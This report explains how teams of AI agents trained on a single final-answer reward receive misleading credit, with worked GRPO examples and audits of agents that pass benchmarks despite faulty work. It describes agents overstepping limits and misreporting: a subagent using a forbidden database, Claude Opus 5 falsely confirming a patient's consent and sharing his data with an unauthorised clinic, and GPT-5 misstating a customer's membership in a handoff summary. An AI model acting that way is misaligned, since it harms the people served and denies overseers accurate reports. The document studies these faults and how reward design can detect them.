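# Credit assignment in multi-agent AI systems trained on final-answer rewards

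## Training a team of AI agents from one final reward

Credit assignment is the problem of working out how much each action contributed to a result. It is an old problem in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error, and it takes a new form when several language models work as a team. One model, the orchestrator, splits a task into parts, assigns each part to a model instance called a subagent, and combines the results into a final answer. Developers can train the whole team by checking only whether the final answer is right. This check yields a single number for work that may involve thousands of steps by dozens of agents, and the training method must turn that number into an adjustment for every step.

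### One run, from question to answer

Suppose a user asks which of three fictitious manufacturers, Alder, Birch and Cedar, was the first to open a factory abroad, and in what year. They first did so in 1971, 1962 and 1968 respectively, so the right answer is "Birch, 1962".

The orchestrator writes three assignments, one per company, and three subagents start work at the same time. Each has its own context window, the stretch of text that a model can take into account at once. The Birch subagent sees its assignment but not the orchestrator's reasoning or the searches on Alder and Cedar. It works through tool calls, in which it writes a request, such as a search query, and ordinary software carries out the request and returns the result as text. After a dozen searches it may have read tens of thousands of words. It then reports in two sentences that Birch opened its first foreign plant in 1962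 and that the company's annual report gives the date. The orchestrator reads the three subagents' summaries, compares the years and writes its answer. A program then compares that answer with a reference answer stored in advance.

Commercial systems work in much the same way. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) describes a lead agent that plans, delegates and synthesizes, and subagents that return "distilled findings" and then terminate. The findings are deliberately compressed. In a customer-support example from Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems*, an order lookup produces more than 2,000 tokens of history (a token is a word or a piece of one), but the main agent receives only the 50 to 100 it needs. This compression loses details, especially after several handoffs, and multi-agent systems typically use 3 to 10 times as many tokens as a single agent on an equivalent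 task. Developers accept these drawbacks mainly for thoroughness, since parallel subagents can cover more sources than fit in one context window.

A run is one complete attempt by the whole team, from the question to the final answer; many papers call it a "rollout" or "trajectory". The trace is the record of everything written in a run. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) treats the trace as a graph. Its points are events (an orchestrator's decision, the start of a subagent, a message, a tool call, a returned summary, the step that combines the summaries), and its links show which event depended on which. A list would be enough for a single agent, but the events of three subagents working at the same time have no single order. The orchestrator's choices also determine which events exist. If it had never delegated the search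 on Cedar, the graph would not include that branch.

For some years, developers directed teams of AI agents with hand-written instructions. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) gave the example of Claude Research, an Anthropic product whose prompt fixed the number of subagents and their roles. The article predicted that models would instead learn to coordinate through training. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, released in early 2026, has an orchestrator trained with reinforcement learning to delegate tasks.

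### From a score to a changed model

Researchers call the system being trained a policy, meaning a rule that gives a probability to each possible action in a given situation. For a language model, the situation is the text so far, and the action is the next token or, if actions are defined more coarsely, a whole message or tool call.

In each training cycle, the current version of the model attempts a task several times, and the attempts differ because the model picks its tokens partly at random. The trainer scores each attempt, then adjusts the model's parameters so that the tokens of the better attempts become somewhat more probable in the situations where they occurred, and the tokens of the worse attempts somewhat less. If some attempts happen to use a good search strategy and score higher as a result, that strategy becomes more common without anyone having to demonstrate it.

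"Better" needs a yardstick, which is the baseline: roughly, the reward that the policy would get anyway. The advantage of an action is how much better it did than the baseline. If the team already answers the factory question correctly nine times in ten, one more right answer calls for only a slight push, and a wrong one for a much stronger push the other way. In the standard notation,

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s),$$

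where $V(s)$ is the average final reward from situation $s$ onward, and $Q(s,a)$ is the average if the policy takes action $a$ there and then carries on as usual.

The two dominant training methods estimate these averages differently. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) uses a critic, a second model that learns to predict the final reward from the run so far. A good critic would give each point in the run its own baseline. Its prediction would rise when the Birch subagent opened the annual report, and that step would get the credit. Researchers still disagree about how good such predictions are for language models, according to *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a separate survey of 47 credit-assignment methods.

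Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) does without the critic. The trainer samples a group of $G$ runs of the same task, with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, and compares each run with the rest of its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

If two of eight runs of the factory question are right (reward 1) and six are wrong (reward 0), the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right run has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong run about −0.58. With six right and two wrong, each right run gets about +0.58 and each wrong run about −1.73. If all eight runs score the same, every difference from the mean is zero and the group contributes nothing to training. Some presentations, including the one in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, don't divide by the standard deviation. Dividing doesn't change which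 runs the trainer encourages, but it gives more relative weight to tasks on which nearly all the runs get the same reward.

GRPO avoids training a critic but requires more runs. A group of eight means eight complete attempts per question, which takes a lot of compute when each attempt involves a large team. GRPO also lacks the critic's moment-by-moment baseline, so every token in run $i$ gets the same $A_i$, from the query that found Birch's annual report to the full stop at the end of the answer. If the trainer applies the same $A_i$ to the orchestrator and all three subagents, the team is learning from a shared reward.

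### Why trainers score only the final answer

An outcome reward is a single score given at the end, for the final result alone. In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, Zhang describes how it became the usual choice. Around 2022 and 2023, the common method was to train a reward model on human preferences and use it to grade single replies of about 500 tokens. Researchers then found that scoring answers to mathematics problems as correct or incorrect, without a reward model, could bring out long and sophisticated reasoning. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, became the best-known example.

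Final-answer rewards are practical because someone writes a reference answer once, and a program can then check a million runs against it for almost nothing. The check works for any route to the answer, including routes that the trainer never thought of. It tests only whether an answer such as "Birch, 1962" matches the reference, so persuasive text around the answer has no effect. A model that grades other models' work is easier to satisfy. Anthropic reports that the most significant failure of agents assigned to verify others' work is to run one or two tests, see them pass and declare success.

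The drawback of an outcome reward is that it is sparse, so almost no step in a run gets its own score. This mattered less when runs were short. DeepSeek-R1 already averages about 23,000 tokens on problems from a hard mathematics competition. In one software-engineering setup cited in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a single agent took about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per task and received one score at the end. Moonshot's technical report *Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026) calls outcome rewards for teams "inherently sparse and noisy", because a right answer does not prove that every subagent worked well, and a wrong answer does not prove that they all failed.

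That remark covers two problems that need different remedies. Suppose the Alder subagent opens no source and guesses 1975. The orchestrator still picks Birch, the answer matches, and training reinforces the guess. In this case the reward is a noisy measure of how well guessing works. The same habit will produce wrong answers on other questions, so over enough runs guessing will score worse than looking things up. Now suppose the Birch subagent gets the correct year by logging into a database that its instructions put off limits. This method would give the right answer every time, and the reward measures only the answer, so no number of extra runs will reveal the violation.

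### Which moment, which agent, and whether to delegate

Assigning credit is hard even within a single agent's run. The Birch subagent might make forty tool calls, with the result depending on just one, the choice to open the annual report instead of a news article. In the survey of orchestration traces, Zhang argues that the longer a run with one shared score, the harder it becomes to tell any single decision's effect from noise. The argument is informal, without a proof or a rate, but it is consistent with the fact that researchers keep proposing methods that try to score shorter stretches. Comparisons between individual steps can be noisy too, so *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mixes a whole-run advantage with a step-level one, and sets the mixture at each step by how improbable the model's own response was. On simulated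 household tasks and online shopping, with fairly small models, the mixture had the highest average success rate among the methods compared.

When a team of agents shares one final reward, it is hard to tell which agent was responsible for the result. Suppose the team wrongly answers "Cedar, 1968". The Birch subagent may have misread 1962 as 1982, or it may have reported 1962 correctly and the orchestrator mixed up the summaries. In both cases every agent receives a reward of 0, including the Alder and Cedar subagents, which did their work properly. Reinforcement learning had methods for this problem before language models existed. A trainer can compare the team's result with the result expected if one agent had acted differently, or average an agent's contribution over all the possible teams it could have joined. These methods were developed for a fixed set of agents, but in an orchestrated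 run the orchestrator decides how many agents to use, and the agents communicate in free text.

Then there is the question of whether the orchestrator should have delegated at all. Perhaps one reference page lists all three dates, and a single search would have done. The value of delegating at some point in a run is the difference

$$\mathbb{E}[R \mid G_{\le t}, \text{delegate}] - \mathbb{E}[R \mid G_{\le t}, \text{do not delegate}],$$

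where $R$ is the final reward and $G_{\le t}$ is the trace up to that point. Each run contains only the branch that the orchestrator took, so Zhang concludes that ordinary runs do not determine this difference unless the policy sometimes goes each way from the same point, or the trainer makes further assumptions. Averaging over past runs is no substitute. If an orchestrator delegates the hard questions and answers the easy ones itself, its delegated runs will tend to have the lower success rate even where delegation helped. A GRPO group offers a partial way out, because all its runs start from the same question: if five of the eight delegate at the outset and three do not, the trainer can compare the two sets of scores. That works much less well for a decision deep inside a run, where hardly any two runs will have reached the same point.

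Research has covered these questions unevenly. Among the 84 works that Zhang collected up to May 2026, the smallest unit that receives a training signal is the agent in 23, a role such as planner or critic in 10, the orchestrator in 8, a turn in 5 and a message in 2. Most of the rest are benchmarks, safety studies and background works, to which this classification does not apply. One person chose and tagged the collection, so the counts are only a rough guide to the field.

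### How large the teams have become

Most academic training methods in the same collection use runs of roughly 10 to 100 steps. Kimi K2.5 uses up to 100 subagents and 1,500 coordinated steps. Moonshot reports 300 subagents and 4,000 steps for K2.5's successor, K2.6, but those figures describe the product in use and not necessarily its training.

Deployed teams have since become much larger. Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, describe one lead agent and 999 helpers at Anthropic that reproduced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. The helpers claimed tasks and left notes in a shared database. They wrote their proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and a grader checked their work on 60 statements, the theorem and 59 milestones toward it. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes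 problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The company credited it to 10,000 agents working for 88 hours, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026). Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, quotes OpenAI's count of 2.7 million messages between agents and approximately 130 billion output tokens. Neither company was training its models in these runs. Training on the Navier–Stokes run with an outcome reward would have meant spreading one right-or-wrong score over all 2.7 million messages.

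## Why a shared final reward misjudges individual subagents

One score for 2.7 million messages is an extreme case, but the same difficulty appears with only three subagents. Suppose each subagent is right with probability 0.8, independently of the others. How much we can infer about any one of them from the final answer depends on how the orchestrator combines their work.

### Three subagents, each right four times in five

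If all three subagents look up the year Birch opened its first foreign factory and the majority decides, the team succeeds when at least two of them are right. If each is independently right with probability 0.8, all three are right with probability 0.8³ = 0.512 and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384, so the team succeeds 89.6% of the time. In 43% of these successes (0.384/0.896), one subagent was wrong but received the same reward as the other two.

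If the question instead covers the years of all three companies, with one subagent per company, all three must be right, and the team succeeds only 51.2% of the time. A success now means that every subagent was right, but a failure doesn't show which ones were wrong. The probability that a given subagent is right while at least one of the others is wrong is 0.8 × 0.36 = 0.288. The team fails with probability 0.488, so that subagent was right in 59% of failed runs.

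GRPO ignores these differences. With six successes in eight runs, every step of a success again gets an advantage of +0.58 and every step of a failure gets −1.73. With majority voting, two or three of the six successes will typically include a subagent that reported the wrong year. That subagent's search queries, misreading of the source and summary all get +0.58, the same as the work of the two subagents that outvoted it. When all three subagents must be right, every subagent in a failed run gets −1.73, including those that made no mistake.

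The same problem occurs within a single agent's work. *ECHO* (Xie, Zheng et al., 2026) points out that assigning a single advantage to a whole run can reinforce redundant searches and incidental reasoning along with the searches that found the evidence.

### Why the errors average out

Training can still work when a shared reward misjudges a subagent in some runs, because being right usually raises the team's chance of success. Let α be that chance when a given subagent is right, and β the chance when it is wrong. Suppose three subagents, each independently right 80% of the time, decide by majority vote. If the given subagent is right, the team succeeds when at least one of the other two is also right, so α = 0.96. If it is wrong, both others must be right, so β = 0.64. The difference is 0.32. It rises to 0.64 when all three must be right, but falls to 0.8⁹, or about 0.13, when ten must be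 right. If the orchestrator ignores the subagent's report, the difference is 0.

This difference is also what training should respond to. If the subagent is right with probability $p$, the team's success rate is

$$J = p\,\alpha + (1-p)\,\beta, \qquad \frac{dJ}{dp} = \alpha - \beta.$$

The trainer can estimate α − β from the final reward $R$ alone, without the values of α or β. It counts a run as $R/p$ if the subagent was right and as $-R/(1-p)$ if it was wrong. The average over many runs is $p\cdot\alpha/p - (1-p)\cdot\beta/(1-p)$, which equals α − β. Policy-gradient training does the equivalent for every token without information about which subagents were right, because it only compares how often each kind of work occurs with the rewards that follow.

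Ben-Gal and Tong (2026), in *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs*, state the general result that a shared reward "follows the right gradient but is noisy". The gradient is the direction of change that most increases the success rate. The result requires fresh runs from the current policy, and their proofs leave out GRPO's division by the standard deviation.

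With that division, the direction still comes out right in large groups. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, prove this for a single model whose chain of reasoning is either sound or flawed. The algebra carries over to a subagent that is right or wrong. With $\sigma$ as the standard deviation of the reward, the expected advantages are

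$$\mathbb{E}[A \mid \text{right}] = \frac{(1-p)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[A \mid \text{wrong}] = \frac{-p\,(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}.$$

For majority voting these come to +0.21 and −0.84. A subagent with the wrong year is still on a successful team 64% of the time, so training reinforces its work more often than it penalises it. The second figure is negative because, at a success rate of 89.6%, each success adds only 0.34 while each failure subtracts 2.94.

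Ben-Gal and Tong prove that rewarding only the agent whose answer the system used trains each agent to get chosen. In their example, a router (a program that picks one of several answers) uses agent 1's answer 80% of the time and agent 2's otherwise. If both answers are correct, the final answer would still be correct without agent 1, yet the rule gives agent 1 an average reward of 0.8. This error is a bias, so more data would not remove it.

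With a shared reward, more data does help, because the typical error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of runs. The last column of the table shows how many runs it takes in the toy teams for the typical error in the estimated effect to be no larger than the effect itself, if the trainer uses the team's true success rate as its baseline.

| Rule for success | Team succeeds | A given subagent was right in a failed run | Effect of its being right | Runs until error is as small as effect |
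|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of three | 89.6% | 31% | 0.32 | 14 |
| Majority of nine | 98.0% | 43% | 0.05 | 135 |
| All three must be right | 51.2% | 59% | 0.64 | 3 |
| All ten must be right | 10.7% | 78% | 0.13 | 10 |
| All twenty must be right | 1.2% | 80% | 0.01 | 88 |
| Orchestrator ignores the subagent | depends on the others | 80% | 0 | no number suffices |

Going from three voters to nine makes the team more reliable, but the reward then carries much less information about each voter. When all twenty subagents must be right, a failure barely changes the estimate that any one of them was right 80% of the time. The run counts are also optimistic, because they assume that the team attempts the same question repeatedly and that the trainer wants only a rough estimate of one effect. Hard tasks are a further problem for GRPO. When ten subagents must all be right, about 40% of groups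 of eight runs contain no success and so contribute nothing to training.

### Longer runs and larger teams

The rows for three, ten and twenty subagents fit the claim that the signal per decision weakens as traces lengthen. In the survey of orchestration traces, Zhang expresses it as a signal-to-noise ratio for the decision at step $t$:

$$\mathrm{SNR}(t) = \frac{\left|\mathbb{E}[A_t \mid s_t, a_t]\right|}{\sqrt{\operatorname{Var}[A_t]}}.$$

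The numerator is the average advantage that action $a_t$ receives in situation $s_t$, and the denominator is the spread of advantages. GRPO scales that spread to 1, so in the toy case the ratio for a wrong subagent is the size of its average advantage. This is 1.02 when three subagents must be right and 0.35 when ten must be.

Zhang leaves the claim as a heuristic because a rate would depend on the noise in the task and on the baseline. In an earlier survey, Zhang went further and estimated that the ratio for a 100-turn run is "roughly 100×" worse than for a single turn, because the total variance of the gradient grows in proportion to the number of turns. By that reasoning, the factor is 100 only if noise is measured by variance, and it drops to 10 if noise is measured by standard deviation, as in the later formula.

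The toy case suggests that no single rate exists. If success requires every subagent to be right, each additional one multiplies the effect of the others by 0.8. But if the orchestrator adds seven subagents and ignores their reports, each of the original three keeps an effect of 0.64. The seven still add noise to the update, because training also makes their actions more or less likely. A long run with few decisive steps may be easier to learn from than a shorter one in which every step can ruin the answer.

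Multi-agent research from before language models contains proofs under narrower assumptions. *Settling the Variance of Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (Kuba, Wen and colleagues, 2021) compares an agent that learns from the value of the whole team's joint action with one that learns from the average value of its own action. The first agent's gradient estimates have extra variance, and the paper's upper bound on it grows linearly with the number of agents. The extra variance comes from the other agents trying different actions, since an agent cannot tell whether a better result came from its own change of behaviour or another agent's.

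Bagnell and Ng, in *On Local Rewards and Scaling Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, proved a lower bound on the amount of experience needed. In their worst case, each of $n$ agents has two possible actions, one right and one wrong, and the learner sees only the fraction of agents that chose correctly. That fraction can take only $n+1$ values, so each trial carries little information, while the learner must work out $n$ separate facts. It therefore needs at least

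$$m \ge \frac{0.32\,n - 1.39}{\ln(n+1)}$$

trials to get close to the best policy. For a city with 100,000 traffic lights and one trial a day, that is about 2,800 days. If the learner saw each agent's own reward, the number of trials would need to grow only with the logarithm of $n$. A right-or-wrong score is poorer still, since it carries at most one bit per run. The bound is less discouraging for language models than it may seem, however. Its agents have nothing in common, whereas subagents are often copies of one model, so a lesson learned from one can improve them all.

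To measure the effect of team size, Ben-Gal and Tong used small language models that answered primary-school maths problems and a router that chose one answer. They compared the shared reward with a contribution signal, which subtracts an estimate of what the team would have scored without the agent. Before training, the contribution signal for one agent role was 0.41 times as noisy as the shared reward with three agents, 0.15 times with six and 0.09 times with nine.

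Reducing noise did not always improve training. With three agents, no contribution signal did better than the shared reward, but with nine, the contribution signal did better in 24 of 30 comparisons between copies of the same agent on the same team. At the highest learning rate in that test, four of the ten agents trained on the shared reward ended more than five percentage points below their untrained accuracy, while none of those trained on the contribution signal did. So noise can make agents less accurate as well as slow their training. But the nine agents did not interact, and the result may not carry over to GRPO. In a separate measurement with three agents, another contribution signal had 0.73 times the noise of the shared reward, but 1.92 times as much with GRPO's division by the standard deviation.

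### Faults that extra runs cannot reveal

This assumes that α and β differ. If they are equal, both expected advantages in the formula above are zero. Suppose the orchestrator always discards the Cedar subagent's report. Training then reinforces that subagent's work in successful runs and discourages it in failed runs, regardless of whether the work was good, and over many runs these effects cancel out. *The Trace Is the State* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measures how strongly a message affects the agents that read it. If this influence is near zero, the later agent is ignoring the message, so its content has no effect to assign credit for. Trained teams can also contain free-riders, agents that do little but still receive the shared reward.

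The final scores alone don't even show which agents affect the result. Ben-Gal and Tong prove that two systems can have identical agents and identical reward distributions even when a given agent affects the result in only one of them. For example, if two subagents are each right 80% of the time, an orchestrator that always copies subagent 1 will be right as often as one that always copies subagent 2. A trainer can only tell these systems apart by comparing the rewards with what each subagent did.

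The subagent that reported the wrong year and was outvoted committed a masked fault, an error in a run whose final result is still correct. Like the guessing habit, this fault causes other votes to produce a wrong answer, so over enough runs the resulting loss of 0.32 shows up in the reward. A fault that never changes the final answer does not affect the reward.

Some faults improve the answer. If the Birch subagent logs into the forbidden database, which always has the correct year, its accuracy rises from 80% to 100%. In the version where all three companies' years must be right, this raises the team's success rate from 51.2% to 64%, so the gradient reinforces the violation. More runs would make the trainer's estimate of this benefit more precise, and the subagent would learn to log in more reliably.

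### Whether harmless faults need correcting

Arguably, a fault does no harm if the final answer is still right. Developers train the team to answer questions, and an outcome reward is appealing partly because it accepts any route to the answer. Correcting faults along the way also introduces errors. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *FAPO* that many models they tried as judges of mathematical reasoning were too critical and flagged trifles such as unsimplified fractions.

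Their experiments test part of this reply, for single models solving maths problems. A judge model found flawed reasoning, such as guessing the answer or skipping steps, in 20% to 40% of correct solutions. When they trained one model on final answers alone, its accuracy rose steadily, but the share of its correct solutions with flawed reasoning stayed near 30%. In a trial run, they gave flawed correct solutions the same penalty as wrong answers. The model improved more slowly at first but later did significantly better on a hard competition exam, so rewarding flawed solutions had hurt its learning even though their answers were correct.

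Wen and colleagues, by contrast, found that training on final answers makes sound reasoning more common from an early stage. Both findings can hold, because the number of sound solutions can grow while the share of correct answers reached through flawed reasoning stays constant. That share may have stayed constant because training also made flawed reasoning more likely to reach the right answer, which would raise β towards α and weaken the pressure against such reasoning.

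The slow start in the trial suggests that flawed successes are useful while a model can rarely solve a problem properly. FAPO, the method that Ding and colleagues built on this finding, gives +1 to a sound correct solution, 0 to a flawed correct one and −1 to a wrong one. While most attempts fail, the group's average reward is below zero, so a flawed success has a positive advantage. Once most attempts succeed, the average is above zero, and the same solution has a negative advantage. FAPO also improved on training with final answers alone.

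These results are good evidence against ignoring bad reasoning, but they concern faults that probably do cause wrong answers on other problems. Such faults may also matter more when the team changes. When a subagent guesses wrong under majority voting, its team still has a 64% chance of succeeding, but if a developer later uses that subagent alone, every wrong guess will be a wrong final answer.

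Redundant searches are another fault that can leave the final answer correct, but they waste time and money. Xie and colleagues gave positive credit only to the final stretch of a successful run, the earlier steps whose findings the agent chose to keep, and the notes and choices involved in keeping them. Their search agent reached 43.4% accuracy on a web-research benchmark, compared with 28.9% for GRPO and 36.1% for a method that kept a running summary, and it used fewer steps than the running-summary method. They also changed how the agent stored its notes, so the improvement can't be attributed to the credit rule alone.

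Rule violations such as the Birch subagent's database login are harmful whether or not the final answer is correct. To train against them, a developer needs to check what the subagent did.

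## How often a correct result hides faulty work

In 2026 several research groups checked how agents had reached the correct result in runs that passed a benchmark. Four of these audits cover single agents. Their estimates of the share of successful runs that contain a fault range from less than 1% to 83%, depending on the model and on what the auditors counted as a fault. In a fifth audit, which covers teams, just over half of the successful runs contained at least one fault.

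### Four audits of agents working alone

Two of the audits used simulated customer service. In τ-bench and its successor, τ²-bench, an agent must follow a written policy while it talks to a simulated customer and changes records in a database. The score depends mainly on whether the database ends in the right state. *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) introduces AgentPex, a tool that uses a language model to turn the agent's instructions into checkable rules. For the airline tasks, it produced 68 rules about what the agent may write and 36 about the order of its steps. It also predicts a sensible sequence of tool calls for each task, then searches the agent's trace for broken rules and departures from that sequence.

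Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, used a judge model to check whether the agent in each run followed the policy, described it correctly, reported data correctly, did what it claimed to have done, respected the customer's wishes and answered the customer's questions. They call a run that passes the benchmark but fails any of these six checks a "corrupt success".

*BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) simulates 47 real cases in which an advocate helped a patient get care, such as a replacement walker. The agent must deal with insurers, clinics and suppliers, and it needs the patient's consent before sharing records. A program checks each action as the agent takes it. A run breaks the rules if the agent acts without a required permission, relies on a fact it has not confirmed, or does something the case prohibits.

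In the fourth audit, *AGENTLENS*, Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026) examined repairs to open-source software from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, where a run passes if the repaired code passes the tests. For each task, they merged several passing runs into a tree of routes that work. Their scorer, AgentLens, compares other runs with the tree and lowers their scores for repeated blind attempts, missing tests or steps in an odd order. A passing run that scores below a fixed cutoff is a "lucky pass".

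| Audit | Models | Grader | Successful runs with a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (they also audited GPT-4.1 and o4-mini) | GPT-5 mini | 48 of 58 (83%) |
| Cao and colleagues | GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking, Mistral-Large-3 | GPT-5 | 27% for GPT-5, up to 78% for Mistral-Large-3 |
| Vasudevan and colleagues | 14 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | a program | 254 of 921 (28%) |
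| Sahoo and colleagues | 8 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-4.1 | a program | 122 of 1,136 (10.7%), from 0.5% to 23.2% by model |

### Why the rates differ so much

A large part of the 83% probably comes from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's habit of writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message, which its instructions forbid. This accounted for 449 of the 723 violations that AgentPex found across 128 of the model's 140 traces. GPT-4.1 did it 29 times and o4-mini never did.

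A long list of rules also raises the rate by itself. If an agent broke each of 104 rules in only 1% of runs, independently of the others, 65% of its runs would break at least one. With six rules, 6% would.

The audits also count different faults. Cao and colleagues count false statements, such as the 48-hour free cancellation window that Kimi-K2-Thinking invented. BABA-Bench's program does not check every sentence the agent writes, so it might miss a similar falsehood. The most common fault it found was a missing permission, which occurred in 164 of the 254 faulty successes. An action or message without evidence occurred in 126 and a prohibited action in 88, and some successes had more than one of these faults.

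AgentLens does not check for honesty or consent. Of its 122 lucky passes, 42 came from repeated attempts until something worked, and 41 came from partial fixes that the tests failed to catch. In one run that AgentLens classed as a partial fix, GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a script to reproduce a bug but never edited the faulty source file. Unless the scorer missed an edit, the unrepaired code passed the tests. Ding and colleagues measured a different problem, flawed reasoning in mathematics solutions with correct answers.

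A correct result is more likely to hide faulty work when the task is harder. In BABA-Bench, agents broke a rule in 11% of their successes on the easiest group of cases, 24% on the middle group and 45% on the hardest. A developer who estimates this rate on easy tasks will therefore tend to underestimate it for the long, difficult work that teams of agents usually do.

### A harmless slip and a false consent form

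Sophia, a simulated airline customer, has seven reservations and suspects that some overlap. Claude 3.5 Sonnet looks up all seven and lists the overlaps, and she asks it to cancel two. It replies that it is going ahead and puts the cancellation calls in the same message. The calls work, the database records both refunds, and the run gets a perfect score. AgentPex flags four messages that combine text with a tool call, along with four lapses of style, such as the remark that her itinerary "now makes more sense". None of this harms the customer. AgentPex also flags the agent's failure to look up the bookings again afterwards, which is a more useful finding because a tool call can fail without an error message.

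In a much more serious case from BABA-Bench, a patient wants a mobility scooter through Medicaid, the American public insurance programme for people on low incomes. Claude Opus 5 gets his permission to contact his primary care office and to sign a consent form for that office. The agent then ticks a box on the form confirming that he has reviewed when the permission ends and how to withdraw it, without asking him whether he has. Later it books an evaluation at a wheelchair clinic that he never authorised it to contact, gives the clinic his date of birth and insurance number, and tells the clinic that he signed a consent for this. The agent could have made all of this legitimate by asking the patient two more questions.

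The 14 models attempted this case three times each. Sixteen of the 42 runs reached every required outcome, and all sixteen included a false authorisation on that consent form. An outcome reward would reinforce the false authorisation each time. Withholding the reward from faulty successes would not be enough, because every run would then score 0 and GRPO would have no differences in reward to learn from. Across the seven hard cases of this kind in BABA-Bench, agents reached every outcome in 52 runs and broke a rule in all 52.

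Models can usually follow the rules when they are given the steps. When Vasudevan and colleagues gave Gemini 3.7 Flash a verified sequence of steps, the share of its runs that reached every outcome without breaking a rule rose from 29.8% to 91.5%. For Muse Spark 1.2, it rose from 44.0% to 97.2%.

Violations often recurred. When a model missed a permission in a case, it did so in at least two of its three attempts 68% of the time. When the same model completed the same case both with and without a violation, the run with the violation was six steps longer on average. A penalty for long runs might therefore remove some violations, but it would not reward the agent for asking for consent.

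Some serious faults occur in a summary that one party writes for another. In a run that Cao and colleagues describe, a customer falsely claims to be a Gold member and demands compensation for a delayed flight. GPT-5 looks up her profile, which lists her membership as "regular", then transfers her to a human colleague with a summary that calls her a Gold member. The run gets full marks because the agent made the required lookup and left the database unchanged. A colleague who trusts the summary may pay her compensation she isn't due. An orchestrator runs much the same risk when it relies on a two-sentence summary from a subagent.

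### What happens to model rankings

In BABA-Bench, Claude Opus 5 reached every outcome in 81.6% of its runs and Grok 4.6 in 66.0%, but both score 52.5% if a run must also break no rules. Kimi K3 drops from fourth place to a tie for seventh on this stricter measure because it broke a rule in 40% of its otherwise successful runs, compared with 14% for GPT-5.6 Terra. With only 47 cases, however, the best model on the stricter measure is not significantly better than the next five.

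Cao and colleagues found a clearer reversal on retail tasks. Mistral-Large-3 succeeded in 68% of runs and Kimi-K2-Thinking in 61%, but excluding corrupt successes lowered those rates to 16% for Mistral-Large-3 and 27% for Kimi-K2-Thinking.

AgentLens ranks eight models by the quality of their process, and all eight hold a different position than they do by pass rate. GPT-4o rises from last to third, while Claude Opus 4.6 falls from third to sixth. But the process ranking measures how methodically a model works only in its successful runs, and GPT-4o passed just 34.9% of its attempts. A developer would still need the pass rate to choose between models.

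A ranking by procedure also depends on the weight given to each fault. Of the three models Sharma and colleagues audited, o4-mini had the highest overall compliance score and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the lowest. But o4-mini was the only one that skipped a required identity check before changing a customer's account, which it did seven times. Most people would rather have an agent that chats while calling a tool than one that skips identity checks. The six-question test has the same weakness, because any single failure disqualifies a run, however minor.

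### How often the graders are wrong

Cao and colleagues checked their judge the most thoroughly. They read all 131 airline successes it had flagged and upheld 124 of them. For GPT-5 they upheld 30 of 32, which lowers its rate of faulty airline successes only from about 27% to 25%. They also confirmed 134 of a separate sample of 150 errors the judge had reported. False alarms were therefore fairly rare, but these checks don't measure how many faults the judge missed. That matters especially for GPT-5, which was judging its own runs.

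The benchmark's scores can be wrong too. In one airline run, GPT-5 correctly refused a refund and offered the customer a new booking instead. The simulated customer accepted and ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent could not make the booking. The benchmark treated any change to the database as an error, so the run counted as a success only because the booking never went through.

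The evidence for AgentPex is thinner. Sharma and colleagues had people check 13 flagged evaluations from the telecom tasks, and all were right. A judge whose flags were wrong 20% of the time would still pass that test about one time in eighteen. AgentPex can also penalise the same mistake under two overlapping rules, which distorts its scores but not the count of runs with at least one violation.

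A program avoids some of these errors, but it can check only what its designers defined. BABA-Bench leaves out 134 conduct rules that require judgement, so its 28% is probably an underestimate. It also relies on a language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, to translate the agent's plain-English requests into actions the program can check. Vasudevan and colleagues tested this translation on the verified routes but did not measure its accuracy in the audited runs.

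AgentLens first labels each step as exploration, editing, testing or bookkeeping, and its labels matched the consensus of seven annotators on 93.8% of 192 steps. This agreement supports the labels more than the judgment that a pass was lucky. Sahoo and colleagues classified 15 of the 122 lucky passes as valid solutions by an unusual route, and excluding these lowers the rate of lucky passes to 9.4%. The rate was 8.3% when they rebuilt the trees from a different selection of passing runs.

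### Faults inside teams

None of these four audits involved an orchestrator with subagents. *MASIF* (Huang, Narechania and Sinha, 2026) measured faults in teams directly, using 1,828 traces from nine pairings of a multi-agent system with a benchmark. Gemini 3.1 Pro searched each trace for local errors that did not decide the outcome by themselves. Most research on failed runs looks instead for the single error that decided the outcome. Gemini found at least one local error in 140 of 258 successful runs (54.3%) and in 1,181 of 1,570 failed runs (75.2%).

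The definition is broad. About a quarter of the faults across all the runs were tool calls that failed, timed out or returned nothing usable, sometimes because of the tool and not the agent. Huang and colleagues also classified what became of each fault. The successful runs contained 225:

| What became of the fault | Number |
|---|---|
| It came to nothing, through a retry, duplicate work, an ignored action or luck | 77 |
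| The team carried it forward without repairing it | 51 |
| An orchestrator or planner redirected the work | 36 |
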